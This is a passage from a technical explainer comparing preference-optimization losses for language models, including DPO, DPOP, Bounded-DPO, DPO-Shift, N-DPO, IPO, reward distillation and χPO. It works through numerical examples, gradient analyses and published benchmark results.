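The table applies five of them to the earlier example, in which B beat A and the data contain no comparison with C. Policy 3, which is new, leaves B at its reference probability and moves probability from A to C. It has the same DPO loss as policies 1 and 2. All values omit $\beta$ and each method's coefficient.

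| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Probability of B (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability of C (unseen) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| DPO gap (higher is better) | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| SFT term (lower is better) | 1.20 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| DPOP penalty (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
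| Bounded-DPO gap (higher is better) | 0 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.43 |
| DPO-Shift gap at $f = 0.9$ (higher is better) | 0 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| N-DPO penalty (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 2.59 | 0.26 |

All five favour policy 1 over policy 2, which DPO cannot tell apart. DPOP alone gives policies 1 and 3 the same verdict.

### Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response

The simplest remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight $\alpha$:

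$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces this term to several works from 2024, including the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Meta also used it for Llama 3.

The weight $\alpha$ is hard to set. In the gradient, the push toward the chosen response is now scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{gap}) + \alpha$, while the push against the rejected response is still scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{gap})$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO part starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the gap grows, but $\alpha$ stays constant. With $\alpha = 1$, the SFT part is 20 times as strong at the first step, and the ratio grows as training continues. Cho and colleagues mapped the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The map looked much like DPO's when $\alpha$ was 0.01 or 0.1 and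 had the intended shape when $\alpha$ was 1. When $\alpha$ was 10, the loss pulled the policy far from the reference model.

These figures apply to the total log-probability of a response. If the training software averages the SFT loss over tokens instead, $\alpha = 1$ on a 200-token response is equivalent to $\alpha = 0.005$ on the total, a tenth of DPO's starting weight. A developer who copies a published value of $\alpha$ has to check whether it was used with a summed or an averaged loss.

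A large SFT term can also raise the rejected response's log-probability. In the earlier example with gradients $g_c = (2, 0)$ and $g_r = (3, 1)$, a pure SFT step, which trains only on the chosen response, raises the chosen log-probability by 4 and the rejected one by 6, because the gradients overlap and the rejected gradient is longer. The gap between the two log-probabilities therefore shrinks.

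Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a deliberately extreme test. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. With the SFT term, the probability of the chosen responses approached one and that of the rejected responses approached zero, while the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew large. The SFT term replaced one kind of over-optimization with memorization of the chosen responses.

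### The worst-case argument for the SFT term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give the term a theoretical basis and call the combined loss regularized preference optimization (RPO). Like POWER, their method looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

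Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward $r$ on the pairs, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline distribution, such as the distribution of chosen responses. A policy gains nothing by favouring a response without evidence from the pairs, because the minimization can lower that response's reward without increasing $\mathcal{L}(r)$.

The problem becomes tractable when the maximum and the minimum change places. For a fixed reward, the best policy $\pi_r$ is then the one from DPO's derivation, and the first and third terms in the inner bracket add up to $\beta \log Z$. Subtracting the baseline's reward leaves

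$$\beta \log Z - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reference model is fixed, so apart from a constant this is $\beta$ times an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the DPO loss when written in terms of $\pi_r$, so the result is DPO plus an SFT term with weight $\eta\beta$.

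Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case method falls short of any well-covered policy by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. The proof lets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ shrink at about that rate, so the weight of the SFT term shrinks roughly as $1/N$. The proof therefore offers little guidance on the constant weights that developers use. In the training setups of two published Zephyr models, RPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations.

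The maximum and minimum can be exchanged if the set of rewards the model can express is convex, meaning that the average of any two rewards in the set is also in the set. Neural networks generally do not satisfy this condition, since there may be no single network of the same size that outputs the average of two networks' outputs.

Huang and colleagues, who proposed χPO, construct a case in which the difference matters. The model can express only two reward functions. For one prompt, both functions give a common response a reward of ½. One function gives a reward of 1 to the first of two rare responses and 0 to the second, and the other function does the reverse. Each rare response has a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data, so the data often contain no evidence about which function is true.

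Always giving the common response would be safe, but DPO with an SFT term must return the policy for one of the two reward functions. If $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log n)$, that policy gives the rare response with the highest reward under its function at least as much probability as the common one. If the function is the wrong one, that rare response has a true reward of 0. If the model could also represent the average of the two reward functions, all three responses would have a reward of ½ and the policy would still favour the common one.

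A larger $\beta$ helps, but the error bound then shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $n$ from a thousand to a million only halves that bound, but it reduces χPO's error bound, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, by a factor of 32.

This result rules out the general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the term does harm in ordinary training. The counterexample also applies the SFT loss to samples from the reference model, while most developers apply it to the chosen responses. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering by CHES worked better.

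### Penalizing only a fall below the reference

DPOP, or DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the chosen response alone until it becomes less likely than under the reference model:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(y_c) - \rho_\theta(y_r) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\rho_\theta(y_c)\big)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

DPOP is identical to DPO when the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the reference model does. Below that level, DPOP counts the chosen log-ratio $1+\lambda$ times. For policy 2 with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the penalty lowers the reward gap from 0.12 to −0.43 and raises the loss from 0.635 to 0.93.

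Policy 3 incurs no penalty because its chosen response is exactly at its reference probability. The rejected response has lost 0.28 of probability, all of which has gone to the unseen response. Cho and colleagues saw the same weakness in a small network with four prompts and four possible responses to each. On one prompt, DPOP kept the chosen response almost exactly at its reference probability but failed to suppress an unseen response.

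The reference model's probability for the chosen response is a sensible floor when that response is a correct solution. But when the reference model has already learned to imitate the chosen responses, some decline in their probability is normal, as the section on monitoring explained, and DPOP penalizes this harmless change.

### Limiting what the rejected response can contribute

Bounded-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture:

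$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\rho_\theta(y_c) - \log\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The mixture never falls below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. With equal weights ($\lambda = 0.5$), the rejected response can therefore add at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the gap before multiplication by $\beta$. A final gap of 2 at $\beta = 0.1$ requires a gap of 20 before multiplication, so nearly all of it has to come from the chosen response.

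The push against the rejected response therefore weakens as that response becomes less likely. It starts at 0.5 times the push in DPO, drops to 0.09 times once the response has become ten times less likely, and is about 0.001 times after a thousandfold fall. From then on, Bounded-DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen response, except that its push toward that response weakens as the pair's gap grows, unlike that of a constant SFT term.

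When training on a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, provided the loss never rises. Policy 2 falls below this bound at $\lambda = 0.5$, because it cuts B's probability to a third of its reference value. The proof doesn't extend to individual pairs in a large dataset, where the average loss can fall while one pair gets worse. The loss also reaches its minimum only when the chosen response has a probability of one, so training still needs a stopping rule.

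To compare the losses, Cho and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. They also trained models on a reasoning dataset and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
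| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO has the best score in every column, but the evidence is weak. Each configuration ran only once. Bounded-DPO leads DPO by 1.6 to 1.9 points on IFEval, where a score in this range has a standard error of about two points because there are only 541 prompts. Bounded-DPO did beat DPO at every mixture weight tested, so its lead is less likely to come from a lucky choice of weight.

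### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, make a smaller change. They multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below one:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(y_c) - f\,\beta\rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

In DPO, lowering both log-ratios by the same amount $d$ doesn't change the gap. With a factor $f$ below one, it lowers the gap by $\beta(1-f)d$, which raises the loss. If $f$ were above one, the same change would reduce the loss. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with $f = 1.05$, the model soon produced unreadable text.

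Protecting the chosen response leaves a smaller reward gap. The next table repeats the gradient example, with $g_c = (2, 0)$ and $g_r = (3, 1)$, for several values of $f$.

| $f$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −2.0 | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.95 | −1.7 | −3.5 | +1.8 |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |

At 0.95, the chosen response still loses probability, but more slowly. At 0.5, it gains probability, but the rejected response gains just as much, so the policy learns no preference from the pair.

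Yang and colleagues prove that, for a small step, the chosen response's gain over DPO is proportional to $(1-f)\,g_c\cdot g_r$. This gain is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, as they did for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The change also reduced the growth of the gap for 81.7% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues recommend values of $f$ close to one.

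With only a small change ($f = 0.95$), held-out chosen responses had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a typical token in these responses was about four times as likely as after DPO.

The quality of the models' own answers changed much less. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 at $f = 0.95$ and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Yang and colleagues tested 16 settings, including schedules that changed $f$ during training. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen, with best scores of 6.74 and 7.04, though the highest of 16 scores is probably partly due to luck. They also report clearer wins in direct comparisons, but the judge was given the dataset's chosen response as a reference answer, so those comparisons partly measured how well the models imitated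 it.

### A factor that changes during training

A fixed $f$ treats every pair alike. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts $f$ during training, for models that process images as well as text. In the training data for these models, the chosen and rejected descriptions often name the same objects. If training makes those shared words less likely, the model may rely on common phrases instead of the image and describe things the image doesn't show.

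ACPO uses the DPO-Shift loss with a computed factor. Writing $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the two implicit rewards,

$$f = \operatorname{clamp}\left(\frac{r_c - \delta\,(|y_c| + |y_r|)}{r_r},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

where the clamp restricts the value to the range from 0 to 1 and the gradient treats $f$ as a constant. When the rejected reward is negative, $f$ stays at 1 until the gap reaches a target of $\delta$ per token of the two responses combined. It then falls, and the push against the rejected response fades. In the example with one-token responses, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$ give a target of 0.2. All three policies have a gap of 0.12, so ACPO is still identical to DPO and does not separate them.

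With long responses, the fading comes too late to matter much. Two responses totaling 200 tokens have a target of 20, and at a gap of 20 the factor $\sigma(-\text{gap})$ has already fallen to about two billionths. The formula can make a real difference for short answers, such as those to multiple-choice questions. The experiments also limited $f$ to between 0.3 and 0.95, so for most of the training on a long pair, the loss would resemble DPO-Shift at 0.95.

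They trained two InternVL3 models on about 320,000 pairs. The table shows scores on POPE, which asks whether particular objects appear in an image.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 14B | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.00 | 89.22 |
| InternVL3 8B | 88.80 | 86.85 | 86.87 | 89.32 |

DPO made both models worse at this task, while ACPO made them slightly better. For the larger model, the fixed factor did almost as well as ACPO. ACPO also raised the 14B model's score on MM-IFEval, a test of instruction following with images, from 0.48 to 0.57, while DPO raised it only to 0.50.

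In these runs, the chosen reward finished near +10 under ACPO and +2 under DPO. Both values are positive, so even DPO left the chosen responses more likely than at the start. The reward under DPO rose and then partly fell back, which is a milder problem than dropping below the reference level. The training pairs are private, so outside groups cannot repeat the comparison exactly.

### Holding the pair's total constant

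The methods so far favour the chosen response or spare the rejected one. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, instead penalize any change in the pair's combined probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x) = \pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

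If the total falls, the penalty raises the probability of both responses, and if the total rises, it lowers both. The preference loss still moves probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. Policy 1 does this without changing the total, so its penalty is zero. N-DPO adds the penalty to a version of DPO that divides log-ratios by length, and N-SimPO adds it to SimPO.

The formula uses each response's geometric average probability per token, because the total probability of a long response is too small and too dependent on length to give a stable penalty. As a result, the term stabilizes the probability of a typical token but does not conserve the probability left for unseen responses. For example, suppose the chosen and rejected responses are both 100 tokens long and start with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token. If training moves the chosen response to −0.8 and the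 rejected one to −1.3, the sum of the averaged probabilities only falls from 0.74 to 0.72, but the chosen response becomes almost 500 million times more likely.

### A comparison on three models

Im and colleagues tested six losses on three models, training for one epoch on UltraFeedback. In the table, the win rates are length-corrected percentages on AlpacaEval 2.0. The other columns show the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

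| Loss | Mistral 7B Instruct: win rate | Change on tests | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: win rate | Change on tests | OLMo 7B SFT: win rate | Change on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | – | 18.84 | – | 4.50 | – |
| DPO | 23.66 | −2.80 | 21.72 | −3.25 | 8.96 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | −0.98 | 24.97 | +3.04 | 9.88 | +0.72 |
| SimPO | 26.34 | −3.27 | 26.74 | +1.14 | 5.15 | −0.73 |
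| N-SimPO | 26.05 | −3.41 | 25.54 | +3.69 | 8.70 | −4.81 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.11 | +3.88 | 4.12 | +0.53 | 2.69 | −4.89 |
| DPOP | 18.22 | +0.81 | 15.92 | +1.38 | 4.42 | +1.28 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for every model. The same penalty helped SimPO less. On Mistral it made almost no difference, and on OLMo it raised the win rate but lowered scores on the other tests by about four points.

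DPOP preserved the models' existing abilities and slightly improved the test scores of all three, but its win rates were no better than before training. The SFT term had the most uneven results, with the largest test gain for Mistral, which improved on all seven tests, and the largest loss for OLMo.

Its win rate of 4.12% on Llama is suspect. On the older AlpacaEval 1, which Im and colleagues used to choose settings, they report 76.43% for this method in their main results but 93.52%, above DPO, in their appendix. The two figures probably come from different runs. The trained model's implicit reward also ranked only 37.7% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. This could happen if the SFT term was strong enough to also raise the probability of similar rejected responses, as in the gradient example above. The low win rate is better evidence of a badly tuned run than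 of the SFT term's limits.

N-DPO differs from DPO in two ways, length normalization and the penalty. To separate their effects, Im and colleagues also trained with $\lambda = 0$, which removes the penalty. The penalty raised the length-corrected win rate slightly on all three models, from 20.21% to 22.10% on Mistral, from 28.50% to 29.41% on Llama and from 7.34% to 8.02% on OLMo. On Llama, length normalization alone scored well above plain DPO, so it may account for most of N-DPO's advantage there. However, N-DPO's own scores differ by up to four points between this test and the main comparison, so differences across the two sets of runs are unreliable.

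### A few tokens carry most of the fall

Im and colleagues also found that after DPO on Llama, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5. But the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically about −10, which by itself makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely.

By a rough calculation from their figures for the other two models, the 4.9% of tokens with the lowest log-ratios accounted for about 68% of the net fall in log-probability on Mistral, and 1.8% of tokens accounted for a similar share on OLMo. Full stops, line breaks, common words such as "the" and the marker that ends a response were frequent among these tokens. If a policy learns to end sentences or paragraphs in different places, an existing response can become very unlikely while most of its wording remains plausible. Im and colleagues suggest that this concentration explains why answers can improve while the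 chosen responses lose probability.

They argue that the N-DPO penalty corrects these outliers because its gradient is inversely proportional to a token's probability. This imbalance between tokens is much milder in the gradient with respect to the logits, as it is in the similar argument by Yan and colleagues.

On Llama, N-DPO moved the lowest log-ratios closer to zero. The results on Mistral and OLMo fit the explanation less well. The average log-ratio per token was lower after N-DPO than after DPO (−0.48 versus −0.30 on Mistral, and −0.38 versus −0.16 on OLMo). On Mistral, the lowest token log-ratio was also lower, at −40 after N-DPO versus −23 after DPO. This may be because the selected N-DPO runs used about three times DPO's learning rate. N-DPO still had the higher win rate on both models, so less displacement cannot fully explain its gains.

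Logging the lowest token log-ratio in each chosen response adds little overhead to training, and it is more useful if the log also records the token. If the largest drops are on line breaks and end markers, the policy has probably changed its formatting or length. If they are on the number or name that makes an answer correct, the model is losing what the preference pair should have taught it.

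## Changing how the log-ratio is turned into a reward

The remedies in the previous section mostly keep DPO's reward and add a counterweight to it. Other losses change how the policy's probabilities turn into a reward gap, or the target size of that gap. IPO and reward distillation replace DPO's $-\log\sigma$ with a squared error that has a finite target. χPO and SquaredPO replace the logarithm of the probability ratio.

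### A finite target for the gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with another has a reward advantage of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. DPO therefore trains towards a log-ratio difference of

$$\rho_\theta(y_c) - \rho_\theta(y_r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is infinite at $p = 1$ for every $\beta$. A pair with only one comparison, as in most datasets, always has an observed share of 100%. A larger $\beta$ only delays the result, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*: it slows the optimizer down without changing where it is heading.

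Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to remove this infinity. IPO maximizes the probability of winning a comparison, where RLHF maximizes a reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

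The distribution $\mu$ supplies the rival responses, and $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. A reward can grow without limit, but a probability stops at one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y' \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

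The expectation lies between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$. The formula does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. DPO's optimum generally has no such closed form, according to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026).

Suppose $\mu$ picks one of two responses at random and the first always beats the second. A response ties with itself, so the first wins with an average probability of 0.75 and the second with 0.25. The exponents differ by $0.5/\tau$, and this is the target in the loss that IPO applies to preference pairs:

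$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\rho_\theta(y_c) - \rho_\theta(y_r) - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2\Big]$$

If a pair's log-ratio difference exceeds the target, the gradient reverses and shrinks the difference. The table compares the log-ratio differences that minimize the two losses.

| Share of comparisons won | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
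| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 69.1 | 4.99 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

The original evidence for IPO was slight. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues claimed better results than DPO only on illustrative examples. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes the test as a synthetic bandit experiment, which involves choosing among a few options and no text. In the later summarization runs described in the monitoring section, IPO kept policies closer to the reference, but its win rates also rose and then fell for most models.

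IPO uses the same target for every pair, so a pair can reach zero loss and still be in the wrong order, as Chen and colleagues show. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one, a policy that meets a target of 5 still gives it a log-probability 15 higher, making it about 3.3 million times as likely. A smaller $\tau$ would correct this ranking, but it would also raise the target for every other pair.

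Fisch and colleagues found that adding consistent evidence can weaken a preference under IPO. Suppose the data rank response 3 above 2 and 2 above 1. With a target of $t$, IPO can satisfy both comparisons, and response 3 then leads response 1 by $2t$. If the data also rank 3 directly above 1, IPO also targets a lead of $t$ for that pair, and the best compromise reduces the lead from $2t$ to $1.33t$.

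### What stopping early can save

A bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently, shows why the size of the gap matters. Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO on such a model moves probability towards responses that only repeat the word most overrepresented in the chosen response. For example, if the vocabulary has four equally likely words and "very good film" is chosen over "very dull film", each step raises the logit of "good" and lowers that of "dull" by the same amount.

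| Log-ratio difference | "very good film" | "very dull film" | "good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.000005 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.000000002 | 0.96 |

At a difference of 2, the chosen response is more likely than at the start. By 6, it has lost almost 90% of its original probability, and the model mostly repeats one word. DPO continues from 2 to 6, while a loss with a target of 2 stops at 2. Even at 2, the repeated word has gained more than the chosen response.

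### Matching the gap to a reward model

IPO asks for the same lead whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better. Reward distillation, the method that Fisch and colleagues propose, takes the target for each pair from a separate reward model $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\rho_\theta(y_1) + \beta\rho_\theta(y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

IPO is the special case in which the chosen response scores 1 and the rejected one scores 0. A reward model's scores are finite, so the gap has a finite target. Score differences are also additive, so the direct comparison of responses 3 and 1 no longer conflicts with the other comparisons. The pairs need no preference labels. Developers can score all responses once, in parallel, before training, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy.

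Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy that minimizes this loss also solves the RLHF problem for the same reward. The proof requires the reference model to give every response nonzero probability and the training data to cover every possible pair of responses. No dataset of long texts comes close to meeting the second condition.

The two-policy example shows what goes wrong without it. Both policies have a log-ratio difference of 1.20 between B and A, so both have zero loss under an IPO target of 1.20 or a target from a reward model that scores B above A by $1.20\beta$. Any loss that depends only on this difference is equal for the two policies, whatever its target. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection to IPO, that it keeps the ratio between two responses near the reference model's ratio but doesn't keep the policy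 near the reference model. A pair containing C would distinguish the two policies, because the log-ratio of B minus that of C is +0.51 for policy 1 and −2.15 for policy 2.

Fisch and colleagues also propose a "pessimistic" version, which does separate the policies. It adds a penalty proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the average loss of log-probability over the reference model's responses. The divergence is 0.12 for policy 1 and 0.93 for policy 2. With the distributions in this reversed order, it becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to responses the reference model often gives. Its theory resembles the worst-case arguments for POWER and the SFT term, in that the policy should do well under every reward model in a plausible set. With several reward models, training matches whichever one the policy already fits best, while the penalty keeps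 the policy close to the reference.

### Distillation under biased labels

The main experiment tested whether distillation helps when the preference data have a length bias. Fisch and colleagues used an "oracle" reward model to relabel pairs of forum-post summaries, then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs. The longer summary won in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the set, compared with 61% in the full relabelled data. They trained small PaLM 2 policies on each set and scored the results with the oracle.

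When the longer summary was preferred in no more than half of the training pairs, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and distilling from an ensemble of five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of the pairs, distilling from one reward model did best. Ordinary DPO with the pessimistic penalty did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that the reward model's scores contributed more than the penalty.

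The ensemble's five members were trained on subsets of the data with different length biases, and the member that best matched the policy often had the opposite bias to the training set. This approach requires developers to know which bias to vary, and they may not always know. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no improvement.

On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, where the researchers introduced no bias, the differences were small. DPO won 64.2% of comparisons with the SFT model, single-model distillation 65.6% and the ensemble 65.8%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. Distillation therefore looks most useful against misleading labels, and its benefit depends on the reward model being less distorted by them than the policy would be.

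### Why a logarithm is a weak penalty

χPO, which Huang and colleagues proposed, changes what a given movement of the policy is worth. With $z = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, it replaces DPO's $\log z$ with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The extra term comes from a stronger penalty on rare responses, for which the KL penalty is too weak. For example, raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 adds $0.5\log 500 \approx 3.1$ to the KL divergence but $0.5 \times 500 = 250$ to the coverage coefficient, which is the policy's average of $z$.

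The coverage coefficient also limits how far errors in the learned reward can mislead the policy. Let $e(y)$ be the error of the learned reward on a response. In simplified form, the argument is one application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[z\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

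The last factor is the squared error on responses like those in the data. When $C^\pi$ is small, the learned reward is almost as reliable for the policy as it is for the reference model. Penalizing $C^\pi$ is equivalent to penalizing the χ² divergence, which gives the method its name.

To turn a penalty into a DPO-like loss, write it as $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, which requires

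$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

For the KL divergence, $f(z) = z\log z$ and the reward is $\beta\log z$, as in DPO. For the χ² divergence, $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2$ and the reward is $\beta z$. But this reward stays finite at $z = 0$, so the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and then the equation fails. Huang and colleagues prevent this by keeping the KL penalty alongside the χ² penalty. Their guarantee holds for any weight on the logarithm that is greater than zero and at most one.

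The table shows how much more likely a response must become, relative to the reference model, to earn a given reward. The first column gives, in units of $\beta$, how far that reward exceeds the reward of a response whose probability has not changed.

| Reward above the reference level | Ratio under DPO | Ratio under χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 1,100 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 490 million | 18 |

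At $\beta = 0.1$, a true reward advantage of 0.7 would make a response about 1,100 times more likely under DPO and about six times more likely under χPO. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the ideal χPO policy multiplies a response's probability by at most roughly $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for DPO. χPO does not similarly limit decreases, because $\log z$ dominates when $z$ is small and responses lose probability much as they do in DPO.

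### χPO on the two policies

Without the factor $\beta$, the χPO gap is 2.37 for policy 1 and 1.44 for policy 2, so the χPO loss is lower for policy 1. Raising B's probability now widens the gap more than cutting A's by the same proportion. In the gradient, χPO multiplies each response's term by $1 + z$, which under policy 1 is 2.67 for the chosen response and 1.5 for the rejected one.

Policy 2 can still beat policy 1 if it cuts A from 0.04 to 0.01 and gives the difference to C, which raises its gap to 2.90. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that such losses allow this because their derivation requires $f'(z)$ to fall without limit as $z$ approaches zero. A policy can therefore reach the lowest possible loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever the reference model and however unlikely the chosen response has become. χPO limits this effect by clipping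 the gap at twice the largest possible reward, beyond which a pair has no further influence on training.

The extra term has a more extreme effect on long responses. In the two runs compared in the section on monitoring, the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses were +5 and −15 in run 1 and −10 and −30 in run 2. DPO gives both runs a gap of 2.0. Before clipping, χPO gives run 1 a gap of 16.8 and run 2 a gap of 2.0. Run 1's gap is larger because $z = e^5 \approx 148$ for its chosen response. χPO strongly rewards a chosen response that gains probability, but it behaves like DPO once both responses are very unlikely.

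### What the guarantee covers

For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, with a suitable $\beta$ and with high probability, χPO's average true reward falls short by at most an amount of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model can represent and $V$ a limit on the differences between implicit rewards. The bound depends only on the coverage of $\pi^*$, which is the property DPO lacks.

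The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference model generated both responses in every pair, that the model being trained can express the ideal policy under the combined penalty, and that training finds the best solution of the loss. The factor $e^{2R}$ is 7.4 when rewards range from 0 to 1 but about 22,000 when they range from 0 to 5. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, which is unknown, and Huang and colleagues see no clear way to choose $\beta$ from data. Setting $\beta$ without knowing the coverage gives a weaker bound, with $C^{\pi^*}$ outside the square root.

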